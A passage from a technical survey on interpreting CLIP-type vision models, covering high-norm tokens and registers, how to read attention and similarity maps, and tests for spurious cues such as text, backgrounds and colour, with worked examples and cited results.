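3. Subtract the empty-string map from the other three, and draw the differences on a second common scale.
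4. Repeat the procedure on a photograph of the thing that the similar word names.

Each prompt rules out a different explanation. Heat that appears for the empty string doesn't depend on any word. If the unrelated word, "teapot", also produces more heat on the object than the empty string does, the map may only be marking what stands out. Heat that appears for "cat" but not for "teapot" suggests features that cats and dogs share.

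The last step is necessary because some words have higher cosines with patches in general. In the example, "dog" has a cosine 0.025 higher than "cat" on the dog's head, but it might do so on any patch of fur. On a photograph of a cat, "cat" should have the higher cosine. If "dog" is still higher there, the difference on the first photograph was due to "dog" having higher cosines in general.

Negating an object in the prompt is a poor substitute for using a word that names nothing in the image. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tested a detector in which CLIP compares the prompts "a photo with no [object]" and "a photo of a [object]". On 1,200 COCO items, the detector had a sensitivity of 37.7 per cent and a false-positive rate of 21.3 per cent. CLIP evidently makes little use of the "no", so the map for a negated prompt would probably resemble the map for the object itself.

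Measuring the problem requires a count over many photographs, though a few are enough to show that it exists. For each photograph and word, one can subtract the mean raw value on the background from the mean on the object, which gives 0.04 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat" in the example. One can then count how often the right word has the larger difference, using equal numbers of dog and cat photographs. If the choice of word made no difference to the map, this would happen in about half of them.

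## Isolated bright spots and high-norm tokens

Maps of CLIP's attention often have a few very bright squares on plain sky or an empty wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced such spots to patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than those of other patches, and argued that the model uses these tokens as storage. If so, a square of sky can be bright because the model stores information in its token, and its brightness alone doesn't show that the model uses the sky to recognise a bird in the image.

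### Long vectors on plain background

The norm of a patch token is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Darcet and colleagues studied these norms mainly in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without text. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent, or about six patches in a 16 by 16 grid, had a norm above 150. The norms formed two separate groups, so a cutoff of 150 distinguished "high-norm" tokens from normal ones.

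In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, the high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. Darcet and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III, which learns from category labels, and in OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. For OpenCLIP they reported norms and example maps, but they ran their tests of what the tokens contain only on DINOv2.

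Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, point out that the model rescales every token before it computes queries, keys and values, which shrinks the largest entries. A high norm is therefore better understood as a marker of these tokens than as the reason the class token attends to them.

### What the long tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network, when a token still represents only its own patch. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours. The model loses little by discarding such a patch, for example a patch of sky surrounded by more sky.

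"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that linear probes recover less local information from high-norm tokens than from normal ones. Probes predicted a patch's exact position 41.7 per cent of the time from normal tokens, with an average error of 0.79, and 22.8 per cent of the time from high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09. The error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 18.38 from normal tokens and 25.23 from high-norm tokens.

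To test for image-level information, the researchers picked one token per image at random and trained a classifier on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for DINOv2.

| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Normal patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 |

The gap in probe accuracy between high-norm and normal tokens is small on ImageNet, where token mixing already gives normal patches much information about the main object. It is very large for aircraft and cars, which require finer detail. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about what the tokens contain,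 but they can't show that the model later uses that information.

### Trained registers

If the model needs storage, extra tokens could provide it outside the image patches. Darcet and colleagues added four tokens, called registers, after the patch-embedding step and trained the models from scratch, learning the registers' starting values. The model can write to the registers and read from them, but nothing uses their final vectors.

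With registers added, high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model, including OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. In DINOv2, the registers had high norms instead. A classifier using a register reached 71.1 per cent on aircraft, close to the 73.3 per cent for a high-norm patch token in the same kind of model without registers. This is good evidence that the registers had taken over the role of the high-norm patch tokens.

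Adding registers improved object discovery for DINOv2 but not for OpenCLIP. The test used LOST, an algorithm that compares patch features and draws a box around an object without using labels. On VOC 2007, the share of correct boxes rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent for OpenCLIP, which also did slightly worse on the other two datasets. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors. In the example maps, these had no spots even without registers, although the queries and keys did. The value projection seems to filter the spots out.

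A clean attention map can also misrepresent the model's computation. Lappe and Giese restricted the last layer's attention in DINOv2 models with registers to either the patches or the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the class token's output almost perfectly. In the largest model, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the patches' contribution had a cosine of −0.0092 with the full attention output, so the map showed a part of the computation that was unrelated to the result. Lappe and Giese say that the disconnect is not this large for every image, and they didn't test CLIP.

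### Moving the spots without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the source of the long tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The tokens appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons, meaning its individual hidden units, were consistently very active on them. This led to a method that adds a register to a finished model:

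1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the patches whose norm exceeds 75.
2. For every neuron in the layers before the long tokens form, average its activation on those patches, and keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
3. For a new image, add one extra token that starts as a vector of zeros.
4. In each of the ten neurons, copy the highest activation to the extra token and set the activation on all other tokens to zero.

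The high norm and the attention both moved to the extra token. The researchers could also move them to any patch they chose, and arranged the spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons, at equally high activations, had no such effect. A spot's position therefore depends on a few neurons, and an experimenter can change it without changing the photograph.

The extra token left OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet at 71.3 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 76.4 per cent for ViT-L/14. Jiang and colleagues also compared ViT-B/16's attention maps with object outlines. The token raised mIoU from 34.7 to 40.0 and average precision from 79.2 to 82.1, but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0 to 74.2. Object discovery results hardly changed, as with trained registers.

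The model does depend on these tokens in some way, since setting the ten neurons to zero without adding a register lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. But accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent when Jiang and colleagues gave each attention head one key and one value, averaged from the added register over 1,000 images and kept the same for every input. OpenCLIP therefore doesn't seem to need stored information about the particular image for this task, which is evidence against the simplest version of the storage explanation.

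A constant can still matter because attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a high-norm token with a value vector near zero, and 0.2 on the other patches. If that token is removed, the other patches receive all the attention, and the head adds five times as much to the class token as it did in training. On this reading, the bright spot absorbs the head's surplus attention.

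The two readings are compatible. Lappe and Giese found that the highest-norm register in DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, which makes it look constant. But a few very large entries dominate that figure, and the rescaling before attention shrinks them, so the remaining entries can still carry information about the image. A token can contain this information even if classification depends mainly on its constant part.

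Jiang and colleagues tested whether the local content disappears by giving OpenAI's CLIP photographs with a misleading word written over the object. The word caused errors in 50.5 per cent of cases. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the writing reduced this to 7.5 per cent, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6 per cent). The model evidently loses most of a patch's content when its token becomes high-norm, at least when an experimenter chooses the patch.

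### The claims after the 2026 reassessment

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original tests on a wider range of released models. They classed the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm.

| Original claim, as they state it | Result |
|---|---|
| The spots are high-norm tokens | Held for the largest DINOv2, but not in general |
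| Training large models leads to high-norm tokens | Held, but some small models have them too |
| They appear where neighbouring patches look alike | Held for OpenCLIP-B, DeiT3-M and the largest DINOv2, but not for all architectures |
| They hold little local and much global information | Mostly held, with a mixed result for position in OpenCLIP-B |
| Registers remove the spots without loss of performance | Held for DINOv2, the only family they could test |

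The second-largest DINOv2 model had strong spots in its attention maps where the tokens had ordinary norms. Attributing a spot to a high-norm token therefore requires measuring the norm.

Darcet and colleagues had already reported high-norm tokens in the Base size of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. The reassessment found that OpenCLIP-B has considerably higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so the problem doesn't simply grow with model size.

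The probes on OpenCLIP-B filled a gap in the original evidence:

| Test | OpenCLIP-B, normal | OpenCLIP-B, high-norm | Largest DINOv2, normal | Largest DINOv2, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position (%) | 6.76 | 8.19 | 45.48 | 7.60 |
| Average position error | 3.87 | 6.38 | 0.67 | 7.41 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 572.54 | 983.69 | 337.20 | 926.34 |
| ImageNet class (%) | 59.22 | 69.48 | 50.04 | 68.33 |

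For OpenCLIP-B, the pixel and class results agree with the original claim. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that high-norm tokens also did worse on position, but these tokens had a higher exact-position score than normal tokens. Their average error, however, was worse than the 5.35 a probe would get by always guessing the centre. One possible reason is that high-norm tokens often appear at the same few positions. A probe that guessed those positions would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise far off.

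Results differed for architectures that reduce or divide the grid. In PVT, which lowers the resolution in stages, the position of high-norm tokens could be recovered from the tokens themselves in 100 per cent of cases, and these tokens were worse than normal tokens for classification. The storage explanation therefore may not apply to every transformer.

All four sizes of DINOv2 were slightly more accurate on ImageNet with registers. The smallest model gained 0.50 points and the largest 0.39. But the smallest model has no high-norm artefacts to remove, so its gain must have another cause, such as a difference between training runs or the extra tokens.

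### What a spot means in each kind of map

Raw attention maps show the problem most directly because they plot the attention weight and leave out the value vector. Suppose a sky patch has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector that would add 0.01 to the score at full weight. A bird patch has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector that would add 0.30. The sky then contributes 0.005 and the bird 0.015. The map shows the sky ten times as bright as the bird, although the bird contributes three times as much. Attention rollout has the same weakness.

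This example is realistic for OpenCLIP-B, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the value vectors at the high-norm positions were unusually short. Gradient-weighted attention and MaskCLIP both use the value vectors, so their maps should be less affected. This filtering may be one reason MaskCLIP's maps do better than maps from the final patch tokens.

Patch-text similarity maps divide every token by its norm, so a high norm can't produce a bright spot by itself. But the large values that cause a high norm can still affect the token's direction. In a simplified example with three channels, the text embedding of "dog" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and that of "teapot" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A normal token on the dog is (0, 4, 0), and a high-norm token on the wall is (60, 4, 0).

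| Token | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "teapot" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, on the dog | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Long, on the wall | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The wall patch is bright for both words because one huge entry dominates its token, and both text embeddings have a component in the same direction. If that entry had the opposite sign, the patch would be dark.

Maps made by removing regions could mark plain background, such as sky, as important because of high-norm tokens. If a method hides all the plain background at once, it may also remove the places where these tokens form, and the score could fall for the same reason it fell when Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons. The size of this effect is unknown, because the tokens might form elsewhere instead. Repeating the masking on a model with an added register would be a useful control, because that model would keep its high-norm token whatever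 the mask covered.

A bright background spot in any of these maps is therefore not enough to show that the model associates the bird with the sky. The spot may mark stored image-level information or a constant that the attention layers need. An association with the background should depend on what the background shows, so replacing the sky with a different plain surface should change the score.

### Two explanations of scattered spots

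*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* instead attributes the scattered spots in similarity maps to features shared by all classes, since an empty string produces nearly the same spots. This explanation concerns the comparison with text, whereas Darcet and colleagues describe an effect that arises inside the image encoder before any text is involved.

Both explanations can be true of the same spot. In the example above, the high-norm token matches a direction that all texts share, so it would probably be bright for an empty string too. Subtracting the average over the two words leaves only 0.03 for "dog" on the wall. This subtraction would remove the spot under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

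High-norm tokens can't explain every scattered spot. *A Closer Look* reports the spots in both CLIP's convolutional networks and its vision transformers, but *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists the convolutional version of OpenCLIP as free of high norms. The spots in convolutional networks must therefore come from shared features or something else that doesn't require high-norm tokens.

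For vision transformers, Jiang and colleagues' method offers a direct test:

1. Draw unnormalised similarity maps for a matching word, an unrelated word and an empty string, and mark the spots that all three have in common.
2. Check whether the tokens at those spots have high norms.
3. Move the activity of the ten neurons to an added token, leave the text unchanged, and draw the maps again.
4. Move the activity to a different patch and draw them once more.

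If the spots disappear in the third step and reappear at the chosen patch in the fourth, the high-norm tokens cause them. If the spots stay in place, features shared by all classes are the better explanation. Some spots could also move while others stay. Jiang and colleagues evaluated attention maps instead of patch-text maps, so their results don't settle the question.

Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that removing high-norm tokens would not be enough to correct similarity maps. They compared every final patch token with the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. For OpenCLIP, it did in 39.8 per cent of images without registers and 37.6 per cent with them, even though registers had removed the high norms. The figure for the convolutional model was 53.9 per cent.

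Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". On their account, image-level training lets a vision transformer spread information about the object over the many background tokens, and the high-norm tokens are only a late symptom. Although they describe the background as a shortcut, their masking test indicates that the model doesn't recognise objects by their surroundings. In a vision transformer trained with labels, they removed from the input image the patches whose tokens were most similar to the class token. Accuracy didn't fall, even with more than half of the patches gone, while removing the least similar patches lowered it sharply. Classification therefore didn't depend on the pixels of those background patches, and their tokens probably matched the class token because attention had brought in information from the object. This agrees with the storage explanation, although the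 test didn't use a model trained on text.

### Clearer maps and better recognition

Shi and colleagues also trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with a different pooling method, LazyStrike. For each channel, it averages only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths the token across its channels. The table compares LazyStrike with the other changes. The papers measure the maps differently, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared.

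| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Effect on localisation | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | Object discovery, VOC 2007: 38.8 → 37.1 | 59.9 → 60.1 |
| Register added afterwards (Jiang and colleagues) | mIoU of attention maps: 34.7 → 40.0 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| LazyStrike, half of the patches (Shi and colleagues) | Segmentation, VOC: 10.7 → 75.9 | 55.8 → 56.2 |
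| Max pooling (Shi and colleagues) | Segmentation, VOC: 10.7 → 71.9 | 55.8 → 53.1 |

Methods that produced clearer maps mostly did not improve recognition on ImageNet. In the most striking case, LazyStrike improved segmentation sevenfold but raised accuracy by less than half a point. Max pooling also produced much better maps, but it made recognition worse. The original model's classification accuracy was nearly independent of whether its final patch tokens showed objects in the right place.

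*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that registers in large-scale CLIP training gave gains of 0.3 per cent for images and 0.8 per cent for recognising actions in video. Gains this small could come from chance differences between training runs.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) provides better evidence for an effect on recognition because it modifies an already trained CLIP ViT-L/14 instead of comparing separate training runs. The method finds artefact tokens after they have formed and replaces them with nearby normal tokens in the final layers. In COCO searches between images and captions, the share with the correct result ranked first rose from 35.33 to 37.47 per cent in one direction and from 56.06 to 57.74 per cent in the other. Results on Flickr30k improved by similar amounts. According to the paper, leftover artefact tokens draw the class token's attention away from useful image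 features.

That is compatible with the unchanged ImageNet accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Their added register keeps a high-norm token that every later layer can attend to, while the replacement removes such tokens after the earlier layers have used them. Matching full captions may also depend more on details that aren't needed to choose an ImageNet class. Testing both interventions on the same model and both tasks would show which of these differences matters.

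## Whether maps expose spurious correlations

Heatmaps have helped researchers find models that get the right answer from a cue that doesn't define the label, as in the invented example of a bird photographed on a lake. In the best-supported cases, the researchers then changed the image or the model, and the change in accuracy confirmed that the model relied on the cue.

### Written text as a cue

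Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in models trained without category labels, including CLIP. The title refers to a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was reacting to signals unrelated to the task. Their method, BiLRP, explains why a model gives two images similar embeddings. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at one output value and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If $R^{(k)}_i(I)$ is the part of channel $k$ of image $I$'s embedding that LRP assigns to region $i$, the value for a pair of regions is

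$$B_{ij} = \sum_k R^{(k)}_i(I)\;R^{(k)}_j(I')$$

Suppose one channel has the value 2 in both images, and LRP assigns 1.8 of it to a printed label in each. The channel adds 4 to the dot product of the embeddings, and BiLRP attributes 3.24 (1.8 × 1.8) of that to the pair of labels. The second-order attribution used by Moeller and colleagues also attributes similarity to pairs, but in BiLRP both members of a pair are image regions.

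The medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. BiLRP attributed the similarity of X-rays from COVID-19 patients to text-like annotations that appeared in both images. Kauffmann and colleagues also trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. But all the positive images came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier was correct on every NIH image, but it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the GitHub images from patients without it.

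One would expect that pattern if the classifier used annotations common in the GitHub collection. However, the two sources may also differ in their scanners or patients, and comparing them doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the annotations. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 40 per cent error rate corresponds to about ten mistakes.

The evidence from photographs is stronger. BiLRP attributed the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks in a convolutional CLIP to a logo with text in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on the embeddings of several models to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and tested them before and after inserting a logo in every image. In an early layer of CLIP, they also removed the feature maps that responded most to text. For a similar experiment with 16 kinds of fish,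 they kept only the test images that contained people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
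| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points and hardly affected the other models. Removing the text features recovered almost all of the loss, which is good evidence that text caused it. Text also strongly affected CLIP in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where a misleading word written over the object caused errors in about half of the cases. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that contrastive training amplifies the influence of text because words in a picture often help to match it with its caption.

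The BiLRP maps attributed the similarity between fish images to the people holding the fish, and for CLIP especially to their faces. Yet CLIP lost only 2.7 points on images with people, compared with 2.0 for the model trained with labels. The maps may still have been right, since a face can dominate the similarity between two images while the embedding contains enough information about the fish for a classifier to use. So a map that explains why two images are similar doesn't establish which cue a classifier built on the same embeddings will rely on.

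### The dispute over backgrounds

Backgrounds are harder to test than text, which is a small, distinct cue that is fairly easy to add or remove. CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark with 45 animal classes, has an "easy" set of images and a "hard" set with less typical backgrounds. Models do worse on the hard set. Agarwal and colleagues, who developed CCI, object that the benchmark attributes this drop to the background without checking what else differs between the sets. For example, flamingos appear in different poses in the two sets.

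They used CCI to sort the errors of CLIP ViT-B/16:

1. Draw the CCI map for the class that CLIP wrongly chose.
2. Use GroundedSAM, an automatic segmentation tool, to separate the foreground from the background.
3. Call the error background-driven or foreground-driven, depending on which of the two areas the map overlaps more.
4. For foreground-driven errors, have the language model GPT-4o judge whether the true and the predicted class look alike. If they do, call the error a fine-grained confusion.

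If CLIP mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah while the map covers the animal, the error is a fine-grained confusion. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the images in the easy set, and 6.23 per cent of these errors were classed as background-driven. In the hard set, it misclassified 46.6 per cent of the images, and 7.26 per cent of the errors were classed as background-driven. Fine-grained confusions made up 60.4 per cent of all errors on CounterAnimal. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on the background to nearly the same extent in both sets, and that this reliance accounts for little of the difference in accuracy.

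The two shares are similar, but the sets have different numbers of errors. As a share of all images, background-driven errors rose by more than half, from about 2.0 to 3.4 per cent. If the sorting is right, the background still accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop between the sets, or about a tenth.

### Replacing the background

An experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this. To build their benchmark, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used the image-editing model Emu2 to place the object from each one in 20 new backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on the resulting 33,000 images was on average 23.78 points lower than on the originals.

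The effect varied greatly between classes. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, which are small birds that live by streams. Some of the new backgrounds also led CLIP to make particular errors. On railway tracks, it often predicted a locomotive or a bullet train even when the object had nothing to do with trains.

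The researchers then altered the edited images further. The table gives the same model's results, with the background-driven errors also shown as a share of all images.

| Change, in addition to the new background | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven (% of errors) | Background-driven (% of all images) | Fine-grained (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 43.7 |
| Upside down | 35.2 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 37.9 |
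| New viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 31.3 |
| Smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 | 23.7 |

In the first row, background-driven errors affect 7.5 per cent of all images. They could therefore explain at most 7.5 of the 23.78 points lost, and only if the original photographs had produced no such errors. By this method of sorting, less than a third of the drop is background-driven, although the editing was supposed to change only the background.

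### How both results can hold

The two results can both be right because the sorting shows where the evidence for a wrong class lies, while replacing the background tests whether the model needed the original background to choose the right class.

Suppose a photograph of a water ouzel scores 0.25 for its own class, with 0.20 coming from the bird and 0.05 from the water. It scores 0.22 for "bulbul", another small bird, all of it from the bird, so CLIP predicts "water ouzel". If an editor replaces the water with a living room that adds nothing to either score, "water ouzel" falls to 0.20 and CLIP predicts "bulbul". The map for "bulbul" lies entirely on the bird, so the error is sorted as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would probably describe the two birds as looking alike. The error then counts as a fine-grained confusion, although CLIP made it only because the water was removed.

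Because the object and the background both contribute to the score, in many real errors the object may narrow the choice to a few similar classes and the background may then decide between them. Such errors can't be attributed to the background alone or to fine-grained confusion alone. The background can also contribute to correct predictions, so these are worth examining too. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that CLIP recognises by the surrounding water, and a method that sorts only errors would miss this case.

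A map of the difference between the "water ouzel" and "bulbul" scores would expose the cue in this example. On the original photograph, the bird favours "bulbul" by 0.02 and the water favours "water ouzel" by 0.05, so the water would be the only region supporting the correct choice. Applying CCI to such differences for correctly classified images would measure how often the background determines the choice between two similar classes.

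The editing may also have exaggerated the drop. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to change only the background. They write that this ensured that only background pixels changed, but a written instruction can't guarantee it. A generative model may also redraw a bird's feathers or a slug's skin, and CLIP could then fail because the object looks different. A useful control would be to have Emu2 redraw the original kind of background, such as a stream behind a water ouzel. Any loss of accuracy on those images would come from the editing. Another control would be to paste the object's original pixels onto the new backgrounds, although the edges might look unnatural.

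Every background appears with every class, so some images show submarines in living rooms. A model could do badly on these because it has lost a helpful cue, because it associates living rooms with other classes, or because the combination is unlike anything in its training data. All three are effects of the background, but only the first means the model relied on the original surroundings.

### Where the sorting can go wrong

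Inaccurate automatic masks are probably not the main problem, since GroundedSAM's masks had an average IoU of 0.93 with the dataset's own outlines on ImageNet-S. But Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name and the words "foreground objects" so that the masks would include distracting objects, such as a bucket. If CLIP misclassified an image because it relied on a bucket that often appears with the labelled object, the error would count as foreground-driven. The bucket would still be a spurious cue, so the share of errors caused by spurious cues could be higher than the low share counted as background-driven.

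Object size can also affect the sorting. Suppose a map contains no information and covers the whole image evenly. If the object fills 60 per cent of the picture, the map has an IoU of 0.6 with the foreground and 0.4 with the background. If the object fills only 5 per cent, these become 0.05 and 0.95, and the map counts as background-driven. CCI's values also tend to favour large clusters. Part of the rise from 15.6 to 33.9 per cent for smaller objects may therefore come from the measure. The images with smaller objects were made by drawing new surroundings around the picture, so the object also lost detail. In one example, CLIP does seem to rely on the background. It recognised an African elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car once the elephant was smaller, and the map moved from the elephant to its surroundings.

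The background spots that high-norm tokens cause could add to the problem, since a map that marks one would overlap the background even if the content there didn't matter.

Across the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested on the replaced backgrounds, the share of background-driven errors ranged from 14.0 to 36.0 per cent. Patch size may matter for some models, but its effect isn't consistent, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. In two ViT-B models trained on the same DataComp data, the share was 23.6 per cent with 32-pixel patches and 14.2 per cent with 16-pixel patches. But of OpenAI's two ViT-B models, the one with larger patches had the lower share in seven of the eight sets of images.

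### What a location leaves undecided

Even if a map highlights the object and the background doesn't affect the model's output, the model may be using the object's shape, its texture, a logo painted on its side or a part that other classes share. These features occupy some of the same pixels, so a map can show that the pixels of a truck matter without showing whether the model would still recognise the truck if the writing on it were removed.

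Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Caption-Driven Explainability*, give an example in which the cue and the object overlap completely. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to distinguish handwritten fives from eights. Every five was red and every eight was green in the training, validation and test images, so the network could do well on the test using only colour, but would then fail once the colours were random. Its heatmap would be on the digit whether it used colour or shape.

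Koller and colleagues used CLIP to distinguish the two explanations. They matched feature maps in the ResNet-50 with similar ones in CLIP's image encoder and replaced the CLIP maps with the ResNet's. Then they measured how this changed the similarity of the images to captions about colour and shape. Colour was the dominant concept until they retrained the network on grey images, after which shape was dominant.

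The method transfers only 3,840 of the network's 22,720 feature maps, and the combined model sometimes chose a caption with a colour even when the digits were grey. The method can also find only concepts that someone has written captions for. A simpler test in this case is to swap the colours of the digits and see whether the predictions change.

### Naming a feature and removing it

Researchers can also try to identify features inside the model and then switch them off. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a token $\mathbf{z}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

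$$\mathbf{z} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The activation $a_i$ measures how strongly direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ is present, and training keeps most activations at zero. Each direction, also called a latent, is meant to stand for one recognisable thing. To identify that thing, one looks at the images in which the latent is most active.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 latents, on all the tokens from the eleventh of the twelve layers in CLIP ViT-B/16. Because every patch token has its own activations, PatchSAE can show what a latent responds to and where. In two photographs of hens, one latent marked the hen in both, while others that were active in only one of the photographs represented "yellow" and "net". Another latent detected the printed word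 "MILK", which an ordinary map over a milk carton could not separate from the carton.

To test whether the latents affect CLIP's classifications, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction and had CLIP classify ImageNet photographs by matching them to text. Accuracy was 68.25 per cent for the original model, 64.82 per cent with all latents switched on and 0.1 per cent with all of them off, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the latents that were most often active for the image's true class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random latents made little difference until the number was large.

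The result shows that the selected latents carry information CLIP needs to recognise the class, but not that this information describes the object. If most photographs of hens in the training set also showed netting, the latent for "net" could be among the most frequent for the class, and removing it could lower accuracy too. To find out whether CLIP relies on the net, one would have to switch off that latent alone and compare hens with and without netting.

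Lim and colleagues also compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens without changing its weights. On a dataset of flowers, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56.32 to 88.07 per cent. Yet on average about eleven of the most active latents per class were the same before and after, and almost none were new, except on satellite images, which had about four new latents per class. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how the model connects existing concepts with classes. Two models can therefore respond to the same things in the same places and still make different predictions. A map of where a latent is active shows what the model has detected, but not how this affects its prediction.

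### Attributing the score to latents

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, address that gap by estimating how much each latent contributes to the image-text score. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents and used it to decompose the class token after the last layer. The contribution of latent $j$ to the score $s$ is its activation times the derivative of the score:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

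This approximates how far the score would fall if the latent were switched off. If one leaves out the normalisation before CLIP's final projection, it works out as

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{y}) - s\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the image embedding, $\mathbf{y}$ the text embedding and $\mathbf{v}_j$ the latent's direction in the same space. A common shortcut, the logit lens, uses only the cosine of the latent with the text. The formula adds the latent's strength and a correction, which is needed because the score depends only on the direction of the image embedding.

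For example, suppose an image embedding is 0.8 times a "bird" direction plus 0.6 times a "water" direction at right angles to it, and the text embedding of "bird" points along the bird direction. The score is 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.288 for the bird and 0.6 × (0 − 0.48) = −0.288 for the water. The logit lens would give the water zero, but the water lowers the score by turning the image embedding away from the text embedding. Removing the water would raise the score to 1, and removing the bird would lower it to 0. The true effects are therefore 0.8 for the bird and −0.2 for the water, so the formula gets the signs right but the sizes wrong.

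Dreyer and colleagues tested their estimates of each latent's contribution by switching off the ten latents with the largest estimates, one after another, on 100 ImageNet classes. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the score fell faster when latents were ranked by activation times derivative than when they were ranked by the logit lens or by activation alone. In the two largest models, some of the most active latents seemed to contribute nothing to the score or even to lower it, which is direct evidence that a feature can be strongly active without supporting the answer.

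The names given to the latents are less reliable than the attributions. Dreyer and colleagues name a latent by using another CLIP-type model to compare the images that activate it most with a list of words, and that model may have the same biases. Most of the 17,455 latents they analysed in ViT-L/14 also scored low on a measure of how similar their top images are, which means that many can't be named clearly. Latents with higher activations were usually easier to interpret.

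### A colour cue in skin images

The most complete case in Dreyer and colleagues concerns skin cancer. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for images of skin lesions. Two of the most influential latents for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. On average, these latents accounted for 4.9 and 2.8 per cent of the total contributions.

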